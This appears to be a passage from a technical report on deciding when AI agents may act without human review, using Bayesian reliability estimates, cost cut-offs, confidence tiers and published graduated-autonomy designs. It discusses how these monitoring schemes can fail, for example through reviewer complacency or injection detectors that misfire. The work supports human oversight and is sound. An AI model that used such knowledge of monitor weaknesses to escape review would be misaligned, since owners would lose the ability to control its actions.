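| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.997 |

The decay factor γ must be at least 0.964 for a flawless agent to reach a lower bound of 0.90, 0.983 to reach 0.95 and 0.997 to reach 0.99. Agents that sometimes fail need a higher γ. With γ = 0.99, an agent whose reliability is 0.97 would have about 97 weighted successes and three weighted failures, which gives a lower bound of about 0.925. With this decay factor, even a flawless agent would need 85 straight successes to pass 0.95, compared with 58 without decay.

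A minimum sample threshold has the same problem if the system applies it to the weighted count. With γ = 0.95, the weighted count can never reach 30. A threshold on the raw count avoids this, but outcomes that no longer affect the estimate can then meet it. The safest approach is to calculate the lower bound from the weighted counts and also require a minimum number of outcomes from the current version.

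### What published decay settings mean

A decay setting can have opposite meanings in different products. The Thompson sampling page for vLLM Semantic Router defines decay_factor as a rate, where 0 means no decay. The default is 0, and the example configuration uses 0.1. The software library muxer instead applies a factor greater than 0 and at most 1 at each update. If that factor multiplies the existing record, a value of 1 keeps all of it and a value of 0.1 discards 90% of it each time. A developer who copied 0.1 from the router to muxer would then have an effective sample size of about 1.1.

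In the router's example, a decay rate of 0.1 most naturally means keeping 90% of the record at each update, so γ would be 0.9. The effective sample size would then approach 10 without ever reaching it. The same example sets min_samples to 10, so if the router compared that setting with the effective sample size, the threshold would never be met. The documentation doesn't specify which count min_samples refers to or how often decay applies. The printed code uses neither setting.

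The later *RL Driven* document from vLLM Semantic Router lists no setting for discounting old outcomes. Its exploration_decay setting, with a default of 0.99 per 100 selections, reduces the rate of random exploration over time, which would make the router less likely to detect a change.

Bob (2026), in *Anatomy of an Autonomous Agent's Learning Pipeline*, reports decay factors of about 0.95 to 0.99 and claims that more than 3,500 session records give the posteriors "real statistical power". Applying those factors at every update limits each posterior to the weight of 20 to 100 outcomes, however many sessions the agent completes. That may be enough for choosing the next kind of work, but most of the 3,500 sessions no longer affect the estimates. gptme's *Thompson Sampling for Work Category Optimization* also advises decay as an agent's capabilities change, but doesn't give a rate.

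### Carrying evidence to a new version

An owner who knows that the agent has changed does not need to wait for a detector. The system can store the model, prompt and tool versions with each outcome and reset the record when one of them changes. But if it reset the record after every small edit to the prompt, no category would ever collect enough outcomes, so the owner has to decide how much of the old record still applies.

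For the 190 successes in 200 calendar edits, the choice makes a large difference:

| Share of the old record kept | Starting posterior | Lower bound | Further straight successes to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 0.05 | 28 |
| One tenth | Beta(20, 2) | 0.79 | 25 |
| One half | Beta(96, 6) | Just under 0.90 | 2 |

Keeping a tenth of the old evidence saves only three reviews, because it carries over one weighted failure along with 19 weighted successes. Keeping half practically releases the new version before its edits are reviewed. If its true reliability were 0.70, it would still have a 49% chance of getting its first two edits right.

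Keeping the whole record can make the new version look more reliable than it is. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem for safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. It shows that using the old system's reliability distribution as the new system's prior gives optimistic results after testing, even if the new system must be better.

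Suppose the old agent's reliability is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.50, and the new agent then succeeds in 20 tests out of 20. If the owner reuses the old distribution for the new agent, the tests practically rule out 0.50, and the expected failure rate is 1.0%. But suppose the new agent's reliability is 0.99 if the old one's was 0.99, and 0.95 if it was 0.50. The new agent is then never less reliable than the old one, but its expected failure rate after the same 20 successes is 2.2%, because an agent with a reliability of 0.95 could easily pass all 20 tests.

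Littlewood and colleagues also give a worst-case figure for the time before any testing. If the old reliability is known, and the owner has confidence c that the new version is at least as good, then

expected reliability of the new version ≥ c × old reliability

If the old version's reliability was 0.95 and the owner is 90% confident that the new version is no worse, this guarantees a reliability of only 0.855. The bound is this low because a worse version could fail every time. The owner can raise it only with evidence about how unreliable a worse version could be.

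### Rare categories and tests before release

Resets do the most harm in categories the agent seldom handles. Suppose the agent issues ten refunds a month and the firm replaces its model every four months. Each version then produces 40 outcomes. Even if all 40 were successes, the lower bound would reach only 0.93, so the agent could not meet a standard of 0.95. Meeting a standard of 0.90 would take 28 straight successes, or almost three months, leaving little more than a month of autonomy. An agent with a true reliability of 0.97 would have only a 43% chance of such a run. A change detector would also be slow here, since 21 outcomes take two months.

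Keeping more old evidence would release refunds sooner, but it assumes the new model handles them as well as the old one did. Testing the new version on past or simulated refunds before it is deployed gives direct evidence. The firm could run 60 cases in a day, although someone would still have to judge the results.

A small test can catch a large decline. If the owner allows at most two failures in 20 cases, an agent with a reliability of 0.95 passes 92% of the time and one with a reliability of 0.70 passes 4% of the time. Showing that reliability is above 0.95 still requires the longer tests described earlier.

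Test outcomes can replace live ones only if the test cases resemble the work to come and the developer did not use them to improve the agent. Repeating a request adds less evidence than testing a new one, so 60 different refunds are a better test than six attempts at each of ten. If the new agent asks a question that the old one never asked, past conversations contain no reply, so someone has to simulate the customer. The simulated payment tool must also return the same kinds of errors as the real one.

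An owner who doubts that the tests match real work can count test outcomes at a reduced weight. If the agent handles 98 of 100 simulated refunds correctly and each counts as half an outcome, the starting posterior is Beta(50, 2), with a lower bound of 0.91. The weight is a judgement, but the owner can check it by comparing earlier versions' test results with how well those versions later handled real refunds.

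## Choosing between fixed rules and the estimate

A posterior shows how reliable an agent probably is, but not how reliable it must be to act alone or how much evidence should be enough to override a fixed rule. The required reliability depends on how bad an error is compared with a review. The required amount of evidence is more controversial, because on one view of decision-making a single choice needs only the posterior mean, however short the agent's record.

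### The reliability an agent needs

Suppose a review costs h and catches every error, and an error that gets through costs L in total, including the time it takes to put right. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost of an action is (1 − θ) × L. If a person reviews it, the cost is h. Acting alone is cheaper when (1 − θ) × L is less than h, or

θ > 1 − h/L

With h = 2, the cut-off is 0.95 for L = 40, 0.99 for L = 200 and 0.999 for L = 2,000. If the loss from an error is ten times as large, the acceptable error rate is a tenth as high.

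Other fields use the same formula. Under Chow's rule (1970), a classifier should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c, where c is the penalty for declining to answer relative to the penalty for an error. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates the cost of a whole workflow from the costs of autonomous and escalated decisions and a penalty for each autonomous error. Minimising this cost for one step gives the cut-off above, with h as the extra cost of escalating.

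The owner doesn't need an accurate estimate of θ to apply the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the decision depends only on whether the classifier's probability of being right is above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, makes the same point about doctors who choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. If treatment always prevents the illness, the doctor only needs to know whether the probability of illness is above a threshold set by the patient's gains and losses.

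### When reviewers miss errors

If a review catches only a share k of errors, the missed ones still cost L each. The value of a review is then k × (1 − θ) × L, and acting alone is cheaper when

θ > 1 − h / (k × L)

For the reviewer described earlier, who stopped 15 of 20 bad emails, k is 0.75 and the three cut-offs fall to 0.933, 0.987 and 0.9987. With k = 0.25, they are 0.80, 0.96 and 0.996. Errors matter just as much with a poor reviewer, but the required reliability is lower because the review is worth less. If θ is 0.85 and L is 40, acting alone costs 6 per action, while a review that catches a quarter of errors costs 6.5, including the errors it misses. A perfect review would cost 2, so the owner should improve the reviewing before releasing the agent.

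*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) also finds that the best policy is to ask for support when its value exceeds a threshold. It adds that unless the agent asks for support, people don't learn whether it would have helped. So an owner can't estimate k from actions that nobody reviewed.

*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a similar threshold for choosing between an agent and a chat assistant, and concludes that a few very damaging failures favour using the agent sooner. This holds only if the agent is slower or more awkward to use, so that its extra reliability has to make up for the inconvenience. An agent that acts alone saves time compared with review, so damaging failures instead raise the reliability it needs.

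The catch rate k also depends on how much reviewers have to read. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), review gets worse when approval requests are too frequent or reviewers are short of time. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of refund errors when refunds are the main job, but only 50% after the owner adds 180 calendar edits a day. If there are ten refunds a day, 5% of them are wrong, and each missed error costs 2,000, the extra missed errors cost an average of 400 a day. That adds about 2.2 to the cost of reviewing each calendar edit, raising it from 2 to 4.2. If a bad edit costs 20, the cut-off for calendar edits falls from 0.90 to 0.79.

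*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) goes further and claims that approving every action at high volume catches fewer errors than auditing a sample of well-bounded ones. For individual errors, this would be true only if the reviewers approving every action were very poor, because an audit of one action in ten can find at most about a tenth of the errors. The claim is more plausible for recurring faults, which an attentive auditor may recognise from one example.

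With fixed costs, the formula gives an all-or-nothing answer for each category. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how partial autonomy can be best when errors spread, for example when an agent enters a wrong address and later relies on it. It multiplies the expected harm of an unreviewed action by 1 + βa, where a is the share of actions without review. If e is the expected harm before this adjustment, the cheapest share is

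a = (h − e) / (2 × β × e)

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. In the book's example, harm is a third of the review cost and the best share is 0.78, which implies a β of about 1.3. If β were below 1, the agent should handle everything alone. An owner would need to know how errors spread to choose between these policies, and a count of successes doesn't show that.

### Confidence tiers

Confidence tiers determine how far the estimate may change a fixed rule. A category's tier depends on the amount of evidence, not on the success rate, so 50 failures in 50 attempts put it in the same tier as 50 successes would. In the lowest tier, the fixed rule applies and the system only records outcomes. In the middle tier, the estimate may tighten the rule but not loosen it. In the highest tier, the estimate may do either, within limits that the owner sets.

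The following procedure makes this precise. ASK means that a person reviews the action, and ALONE means that the agent proceeds without review.

```
Inputs for one category:
  s, f        successes and failures of the current version,
              scaled down to the effective sample size
  a, b        prior, chosen before looking at the record
  h, L, k     cost of a review, cost of an error,
              share of errors that a review catches
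  fixed_rule  ASK or ALONE
  locked      true if no record may change the fixed rule

cutoff  = 1 - h / (k * L)
enough  = smallest n with cutoff^(n + 1) <= 0.05
p_above = P(theta > cutoff) under Beta(a + s, b + f)

if locked:                               return fixed_rule
if s + f < 10:                           return fixed_rule
if p_above <= 0.20:                      return ASK
if s + f >= enough and p_above >= 0.95:  return ALONE
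return fixed_rule
```

"Enough" is the number of consecutive successes that would raise the lower bound to the cut-off under a uniform prior. Under that prior, no shorter record could release the category anyway. Requiring this minimum protects against an overconfident prior, like the Beta(19, 1) mentioned earlier. With a cut-off of 0.95, the procedure requires 58 real outcomes whatever the prior.

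The owner chooses the limits of 10, 0.20 and 0.95. They make tightening easier than loosening, because a mistaken tightening only adds some reviews. With a cut-off of 0.95, one failure in the first ten outcomes triggers review, and six more successes restore the fixed rule. Tightening whenever the posterior mean fell below the cut-off would be too strict, since even ten successes out of ten give a mean of only 0.92.

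For the office agent, suppose that h is 2, reviews catch every error, and colleagues can correct the agent in chat, so the fixed rule there is ALONE:

| Action category | L | Cut-off | Outcomes (needed to loosen) | P(θ > cut-off) | Fixed rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar edits | 20 | 0.90 | 200 (28) | 0.99 | ASK | ALONE |
| Chat replies | 40 | 0.95 | 50 (58) | 0.11 | ALONE | ASK |
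| External emails | 200 | 0.99 | 8 (298) | 0.09 | ASK | ASK |
| Refunds (locked) | 2,000 | 0.999 | 3 (2,994) | Below 0.001 | ASK | ASK |

Based on the estimate, the system releases calendar edits without review and sends chat replies to reviewers, although the agent succeeds at more than 90% of both. Emails and refunds still follow their fixed rules, and the system keeps recording the reviewers' verdicts.

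The closest experimental evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy from rewards. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) trained policies on fixed sets of past data. The method copied an existing baseline policy where the data contained too few examples of an action in a given situation, and followed its own estimates elsewhere. A variant could use a poorly sampled action less often than the baseline did, but never more often, which resembles the middle tier.

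Both methods were tested on a small grid that an agent had to cross, using 100,000 generated datasets and measuring the worst 1% of runs as well as the average. Ordinary learning sometimes produced terrible policies because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. A rival method had a very good average but also some catastrophic runs. The tighten-only variant outperformed the baseline even in its worst runs, and did better than plain copying in most tests. Copying did slightly better when the data came from random behaviour instead of the baseline.

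The proof of safety covers only the copying method, and it requires far more data than the experiments used. The paper's formula requires about eight million examples of each action in each square to limit the loss on this grid to 0.1 with 95% confidence, while the benchmarks used thresholds such as 10 and 20. The support for small thresholds is therefore experimental, and it comes from grids and simulated helicopters, not office work.

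*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested a similar arrangement on agent actions such as shell commands. Fixed rules decide first, and a language model judges the remaining cases, but its verdict applies only when its confidence is high. On 630 actions, the rules alone missed 6.1% of dangerous actions, and adding the judge reduced this to 0.9% without increasing the false alarm rate. In an earlier version, a judge that ruled on every action raised the false alarm rate from 2.3% to 9.0%. The results support letting a confident estimate tighten a rule, but the confidence here is the judge's own assessment and isn't based on a record of outcomes.

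### The case against tiers

The objection to tiers comes from health economics. *The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) proposed a decision-making approach to evaluating medical technologies, and *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis* (Claxton, Neumann and colleagues, 2001) applied it to a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Claxton and colleagues argue that doctors should choose the treatment with the highest expected benefit, however uncertain that benefit is, and that uncertainty matters only to the separate decision of whether to gather more information.

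For one action, the expected cost of acting alone is (1 − posterior mean) × L. Posteriors of Beta(9, 1) and Beta(900, 100) both have a mean of 0.90, so they give the same expected cost and should lead to the same decision. With a cut-off of 0.95 and a uniform prior, the posterior mean passes after 19 straight successes. The lower bound passes only after 58, and a Bayesian would say that the extra 39 reviews need a justification.

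Even when the estimate governs many actions, both posteriors give the same expected cost if each error costs the same. Over 100 emails, the expected number of errors is ten under both. But the standard deviation is 9.5 errors under Beta(9, 1) and about 3 under Beta(900, 100), so if the firm would lose a client after 25 bad emails, the shorter record is much more dangerous. Uncertainty also matters if errors compound. When damage depends on two errors coinciding, the expected damage is proportional to the average of (1 − θ)², which is 82% higher under Beta(9, 1) than if θ were known to be 0.90.

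A stronger reply is that the prior may be wrong. Manski quotes the statistician James Berger's warning that a Bayesian analysis can "be terrible in a practical sense if an inappropriate prior distribution is used". Suppose an agent has a true reliability of 0.90 in each of 20 categories. Each category has a 13.5% chance of 19 straight successes, so a rule based on the posterior mean would release two or three of them. The uniform prior implies that the released categories have an average reliability of 0.952, but every release would be a mistake because their true reliability is 0.90.

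This example also answers the argument that owners need tiers because they select the most favourable estimates. As shown earlier, selection does no harm if the prior matches how reliability varies between categories, so the argument holds only if the prior is wrong.

However, a doubtful prior does not justify the usual 95% standard. Manski objects that such conventions ignore how much harm each kind of mistake does, and prefers to judge a decision rule by its regret, the expected loss compared with the best choice. Suppose the owner reviews 58 actions and then makes one final decision, with h = 2 and L = 40. For each rule, the table gives the average regret per later action at the true reliability where that regret is highest.

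| Rule for release | Failures allowed in 58 | Highest average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound above 0.95 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Posterior mean above 0.95 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Raw success rate above 0.95 | 2 | 0.20 |

The lower bound does worst because it keeps many good agents under review. An agent with a reliability of 0.98 has a 69% chance of at least one failure in 58 attempts, and each unnecessary review wastes 1.2 on average. The raw success rate does best. This agrees with Manski's report that choosing the option with the better average comes close to minimising the highest regret in common settings. He also describes a cancer trial that enrolled 1,939 patients to meet conventional standards, when 488 patients would have been enough under a regret standard based on the trial's own assumptions.

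The regret calculation assumes that the owner never revisits the decision. In practice, an agent under review keeps building a record and can still be released later. But if nobody checks the agent's work after release, there will be no evidence to show that releasing it was a mistake.

The best argument for continuing to review after the estimate favors acting alone is that review provides information, and this holds even for someone who trusts the prior. After 19 straight successes, acting alone costs 1.90 per action and review costs 2, so reviewing another 39 actions would add about 3.7 to the total cost. The owner would then use the posterior mean to decide again, and would keep reviewing if two or more of the 39 had failed. Averaged over the posterior, this second decision saves about 0.51 on every later action, so the extra reviews lower the total cost if the agent will handle at least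 eight more actions after them.

The gain disappears if someone labels the agent's unsupervised actions just as carefully, because those labels provide the same information without review. It is also too small to matter for a category with only five actions left to handle. Claxton and colleagues argue that it can't be efficient to demand the same standard of evidence regardless of how many patients could benefit or what more evidence would cost. The procedure above applies such a uniform standard, since its requirements ignore how often an action occurs. An owner with a good prior and time for these calculations could do without the tiers. Other owners can use them as a rough substitute, though they tend to require too much review.

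### Smooth weighting

With hard tiers, a single outcome can determine whether a person reviews the agent's actions. With a cut-off of 0.95 and a fixed rule of ASK, a person reviews every action until the agent has succeeded 58 times in a row, then reviews none. If the next action fails, the probability that θ exceeds 0.95 drops to 0.81, review resumes, and the agent needs 33 more successes before review stops again.

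The owner could instead give the estimate more influence gradually as the record grows, for example by weighting the observed success rate by n / (n + m) and a reliability implied by the fixed rule by m / (n + m). But this is the same as using a Beta prior worth m imaginary outcomes, so the owner still has to choose a prior. To make the posterior mean about as cautious as the lower bound, the prior would have to be roughly Beta(1, 3), and the mean would then pass 0.95 only after 57 straight successes. That prior puts the expected failure rate at three in four, which few owners believe about an agent they have just installed. The decision also still changes abruptly when the mean crosses the cut-off, even though the estimate changes smoothly.

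Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, smooth the decision itself. Their method replaces the minimum count with an error budget. The policy may depart from the baseline in each situation as long as

sum over actions of (uncertainty × change in probability) ≤ budget

The uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so an action can change more the more it has been sampled. On randomly generated problems and a simulated helicopter task, this method did better than hard thresholds, on average and in the worst runs. It was also less sensitive to its setting on the helicopter task, but its proven guarantee is weaker than the hard threshold's.

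If the budget were applied to permissions, the share of actions the agent could handle alone would grow with √n. If emails reached full autonomy at 298 outcomes, the agent could send 16% of them without review after eight successes, and half after 75. An email error costs 200 and a review costs 2, so if the agent's true reliability were 0.90, each unreviewed email would cost 18 more on average than a reviewed one. With 16% of emails unreviewed, the extra cost would average about 2.9 across all emails, which is more than the 2 per email it costs to review them all. If the agent were perfect, the same policy would save only 0.33 per email.

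The square-root rule suits problems where trying an action too early is about as harmful as trying it too late. Smoothing the transition is safer after a category has qualified for release. The owner could then reduce the share of reviewed actions from 100% to 50% and later to 10%, instead of ending review at once. Reviewers would keep producing labels, and the agent would never act alone on a record that is too short.

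### Actions that stay under fixed rules

Some actions should stay under fixed rules regardless of the agent's record on them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking a person when the probability of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or it exceeds a spending limit. Any one of these conditions is enough, so a high success rate can't make up for irreversibility. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), rules that forbid an action take priority over rules that allow it, and actions covered by neither go to a person. The procedure above checks for locked categories first so that a high reliability estimate can't override a fixed rule.

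The main argument for locking a category is that the agent may never produce enough evidence. Showing that fewer than one refund in 1,000 goes wrong takes about 3,000 refunds without a failure. At ten refunds a month, this would take 25 years, and the firm would replace the agent many times before then. Even an agent that fails once in 2,000 refunds has just a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure.

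An average also hides how much the severity of errors varies. Suppose that 95% of refund errors cost 20 and the other 5% cost 20,000. The average cost is then 1,019, which gives a cut-off of 0.998. But there is a 36% chance that the first 20 errors are all small. An owner who estimated L from those errors would set it at 20 and accept a reliability of 0.90. Recording more successes wouldn't correct the estimate of L, because only further errors show how much errors cost.

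The record may also stop being a good guide to the agent's reliability once the owner releases the category. If customers learn that nobody checks refunds, some will make false claims, and the agent's success rate on honest requests won't show how it handles false ones. Fixed rules have trouble with such cases too. Yang found that adding rules for cloud software did not help at all with threats in which harmful and harmless actions look the same. A rule that sends every refund to a person avoids this problem because it applies to honest and false claims alike.

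Armesto and Kolb (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of Intent* that two steps can each be allowed while the combination is forbidden, as when the same person drafts a payment and approves it. This is another reason for fixed rules, because separate records for each category can't reveal a forbidden combination, however long they are. The paper also proposes that more severe actions should need a higher probability of being authorised. Its framework is conceptual, and the paper presents no test of it.

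Irreversibility alone is a poor reason to require approval for a whole category of actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts sending an email as irreversible, so under its rule the office agent would need approval for every email to a client. Most bad emails do limited harm, and a second email can correct them. But the firm can't undo most of the damage from a payment to a fraudster or a leaked client list. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* therefore classifies actions by both reversibility and impact. It warns that broad classes block safe actions and that very narrow ones are hard to maintain.

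The owner can often make an action less harmful instead of trying to prove that the agent is almost perfect. If a limit of £30 per refund reduced the cost of an error from 2,000 to 40, the cut-off for small refunds would fall from 0.999 to 0.95, and 58 successes in a row would be enough to release them. Larger refunds would stay locked, and successes on small refunds would not count towards releasing the larger ones. The owner would also need a limit on the daily total, since an agent that repeated one mistake 100 times could still pay out £3,000.

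## Raising and lowering an agent's autonomy

Under the procedure in the previous section, either a person reviews every action in a category or the agent acts alone. Several designs published in 2026 have more than two levels, called autonomy tiers, each of which sets what the agent may do without a person's approval. The designs differ in what they measure, who approves a promotion and what causes a demotion.

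*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, an August 2026 post from Amazon Web Services, describes a system with one trust score for each agent. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) tracks how often a person corrects the agent at each skill. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) also sets an autonomy level for each skill, but leaves open what record should justify a promotion. *Dynamic Confidence Bands per Action Type* (Assuncao, 2026) replaces tiers with two confidence limits for each type of action, which the software recalculates after every outcome.

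| Design | Unit of trust | Evidence for more autonomy | Who authorises it | What reduces autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Whole agent | Weighted score over 50 actions | Automatic | Low score, safety below its floor, or a detected injection attack |
| Weber and Taneja | Skill | Low and falling correction rate | A person | High correction rate or unfamiliar inputs |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Skill | Left open | A person | Severe regression |
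| Assuncao | Action type | Recent successes | Automatic | Recent failures |

There is little evidence that any of these rules works. AWS reports no results, and Larsen and Moghaddam's position paper proposes a rule that has not been tested. Assuncao published the method to keep it free for anyone to use, and the abstract lists a worked example and an evaluation method but no results. Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot, but it did not test promotion decisions.

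### A promotion and a demotion with one score

AWS calculates the score from five measures over the agent's latest 50 actions:

score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

Accuracy is how often the agent completes tasks correctly, and safety is how well it stays within its permitted tools and limits. Consistency is how predictably it uses tools. Compliance covers its reasoning before it acts and how well it follows guardrails, and efficiency falls when it retries needlessly. Every new agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests.

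| Tier | Score range | What the agent may do | Score needed to enter from below |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0–40 | Read and list | – |
| T2 | 41–70 | Write, with a person approving high-risk actions | 46 |
| T3 | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review | 76 |
| T4 | 91–100 | Everything, with audits afterwards | 96 |

Each entry score is five points above the bottom of its range, and the agent's score must stay above it for a whole window of 50 actions.

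Suppose the office agent is in T2 and scores 90 for accuracy, 80 for safety, 75 for consistency, 70 for compliance and 60 for efficiency. Its overall score is 22.5 + 16 + 15 + 14 + 9 = 76.5. If the overall score stays above 76 for 50 actions, the agent moves up to T3. Suppose a calendar tool then changes and accuracy falls from 90 to 66. The overall score drops six points to 70.5, which is below the T3 range, so the agent returns to T2 immediately. To get back to T3, it must again keep its overall score above 76 for 50 actions.

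The 50-action requirement already prevents an agent from regaining a tier quickly. Without the margin, however, an agent could enter T3 with a score of 71 and lose the tier at its next mistake. If each measure is an average over the window, a mistake that affects only accuracy lowers the score by half a point, because one action is 2% of the window and accuracy has a quarter of the weight. It would then take 11 extra mistakes to fall from 76 to below 71. The margin protects less against actions that score zero on all five measures. Each lowers the score by two points, so three are enough to lose the tier.

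Safety has a separate floor because a weighted average can hide a dangerous weakness. An agent with 50 for safety and 100 for everything else would score 90, well within T3. If safety falls below the floor, the system moves the agent down regardless of its overall score and restores its last known stable version. AWS doesn't give a value for the floor.

### What 50 actions can establish

If all 50 actions in the window succeed, the lower bound under a uniform prior is 0.94. One failure reduces it to 0.91 and two reduce it to 0.88. A single window therefore can't show that an agent's reliability is above 0.95, let alone the 0.99 that the office agent needed for external emails. Requiring the agent to hold its score for a whole window adds some evidence, because 50 consecutive scores, each covering the previous 50 actions, draw on 99 actions. If all 99 succeed, the lower bound is 0.97.

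But the score is not a success probability. An agent with 100 on the other four measures needs an accuracy of only 84 to reach the 96 points for T4, and it can stay there with an accuracy of 64. An agent that often fails would probably lose points on other measures too, but the formula does not require this. An agent with an efficiency of 70 and 100 on every other measure would score 95.5 and miss T4, although it makes no errors.

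A single score also combines easy and hard kinds of work. With the office agent's usual mix, a window of 50 actions would average about 38 calendar edits, ten chat replies, one or two emails and 0.6 refunds. Although 56% of windows would contain no refunds, T4 would let the agent issue them without approval.

Separate guidance from AWS avoids this by sorting actions by risk. Low-risk, reversible actions proceed automatically, medium-risk ones proceed with the operator's knowledge, and high-risk or irreversible ones need approval. An owner could combine the two schemes. In the graduated system, a single rule that forbids an action overrides any number of rules that permit it, so a permanent ban on unapproved refunds would hold in every tier.

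### Separate levels for each skill

In the design by Weber and Taneja, the agent first observes a skill without producing anything. It then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, later proposes actions that a person approves, and finally acts alone under monitoring. Moving from observation to drafts takes only a person's authorisation. Each later promotion has four conditions:

1. The correction rate, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct, is lower in the latest window than three windows earlier.
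2. The correction rate is at or below a set limit.
3. If a validated quality scorer is available, a set share of the outputs reaches a minimum quality.
4. A person authorises the promotion.

The paper lets the owner choose the window length and the limits. Suppose a window is 20 emails and the limit is 5%. If a person corrects four emails in the first window, then three, two and one in the next three windows, the fourth window meets the first two conditions. On its own, that window gives a lower bound of only 0.79.

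The first condition suits an agent that is still learning, but an agent that never makes a mistake can never be promoted under it, because its correction rate can't be lower than it was three windows ago. An agent with a steady correction rate of 5% would pass the condition by chance in about a third of comparisons. An owner could avoid both problems by dropping the condition once the rate is low.

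Promotion checks use windows that don't overlap, which limits the repeated-checking problem described earlier. A run of 100 actions contains five separate windows of 20, instead of 81 overlapping ones. Even so, an agent with a true reliability of 0.85 has an 18% chance of needing at most one correction in any one window, and a 62% chance of reaching that standard in at least one of five. The person who authorises the promotion can guard against this by looking at the whole record instead of just the window that passed.

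The pilot tested a different part of the design, in which software generates several answers, scores them and chooses or combines the best. A Qwen model answered 40 to 60 prompts for each condition, and a Gemma model scored the answers on six qualities. The average score was 0.717 with plain document retrieval and 0.957 after the system had turned an expert's material into guidance on method and style. The average fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and a different way of combining answers restored it to 0.957. The Gemma model both ranked the candidate answers and produced the reported scores, which favours any method that selects among several answers. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals, and the answers were scored before any person had checked them.

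Larsen and Moghaddam use four levels of autonomy: shadow, assist, autonomous-sampled and full. In shadow, the agent drafts actions but never carries them out. In assist, a person approves each draft. In autonomous-sampled, the agent acts and a person checks a sample, and in full, it acts freely and is audited later. The same sales agent can be at full for assessing potential customers and at shadow for negotiating contracts. Sensitive actions, such as large refunds, still need a person's approval whatever the agent's record elsewhere. The language model can't change its own level, and ordinary code checks the level before each external action.

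The sampled level still provides new outcomes after release, but slowly. The change detector described earlier needed about 21 outcomes to detect a fall in reliability from 0.95 to 0.70. If a person checks one calendar edit in ten, collecting that many outcomes would take about 210 edits, of which about 63 would be wrong.

Assuncao also keeps a separate record for each type of action, but lets software loosen the rules without a person's approval. Each type has a low and a high confidence limit. The agent acts alone if its confidence is above the high limit, and a person reviews the action in full if it is below the low limit. Anything in between gets a quick check. Suppose the limits are 0.4 and 0.6 for chat replies, and 0.7 and 0.9 for emails. With a confidence of 0.65, the agent would send a chat reply without review, but a person would review an email in full. Recent failures raise both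 limits and recent successes lower them.

### Why demotion is usually faster than promotion

When an agent is very reliable, one failure is much stronger evidence than one success. Suppose the office agent's reliability at emails is either 0.995 or, after some unnoticed change, 0.90. At the earlier costs of 2 for a review and 200 for an error, skipping review costs 18 more per email than reviewing if reliability is 0.90, but saves 1 per email if it is 0.995. The owner should require review whenever the probability that reliability has dropped to 0.90 exceeds 1/19, about 5%.

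If that probability starts at 1%, a single failure raises it to 17%, because a failure is 20 times as likely from the worse agent. That is enough to remove autonomy, and review should start immediately. Each later success is only 1.1 times as likely from the better agent, so restoring autonomy under the same standard takes 13 successes in a row to bring the probability back below 5%.

Fast demotion becomes expensive if it happens too often. For calendar edits, a review costs 2 and an error costs 20, so an agent with a reliability of 0.95 saves 1 per edit by acting alone. Suppose someone checks its work after every 20 edits, demotes it if there are too many errors, and restores its autonomy after 60 reviewed edits:

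| Errors in 20 that trigger demotion | Chance of a false demotion per window | Share of edits under needless review | Chance of catching a fall to 0.70 in one window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 44% | 99% |
| 3 | 8% | 18% | 96% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 5% | 89% |

Demoting after two errors instead of four makes the owner slightly more likely to catch a real decline in the first window, but puts a good agent under needless review almost half the time. Weber and Taneja use a rate instead of single errors so that ordinary variation doesn't keep raising and lowering a skill's autonomy.

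False demotions add to the reviewers' workload, which can make them miss errors in other categories. Under the AWS rules, a false safety alarm would also undo a recent update to the agent. Those rules demote an agent when prompt injection is detected, which is text that tries to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions. One detection method looks for known phrases, so an agent that quoted such a phrase from a client's email in its reply could lose a tier without having obeyed it. Blocking that reply and asking a person to look at it would be much less disruptive than a demotion.

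### Few corrections or little checking

A low correction rate may mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped looking. If reviewers never correct good work,

correction rate = share of errors caught × (1 − θ)

Suppose the agent's reliability stays at 0.85 while the share of errors its reviewer catches falls from 90% to 30%. The correction rate drops from 13.5% to 4.5%. With a limit of 5%, the agent would meet both correction-rate conditions for promotion, although only the reviewer's performance changed.

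Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness and cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey on automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully as one comes to rely on it. They don't measure complacency in their pilot. GitLab, which makes software development tools, warns that reviews become a formality as volume grows, and that a checkpoint where nobody really checks is worse than none because it gives false reassurance. Its example is a firm whose engineers couldn't keep up with code changes from agents and put off reviewing them. This is only an anecdote, but it describes the conditions in which a correction rate is least trustworthy.

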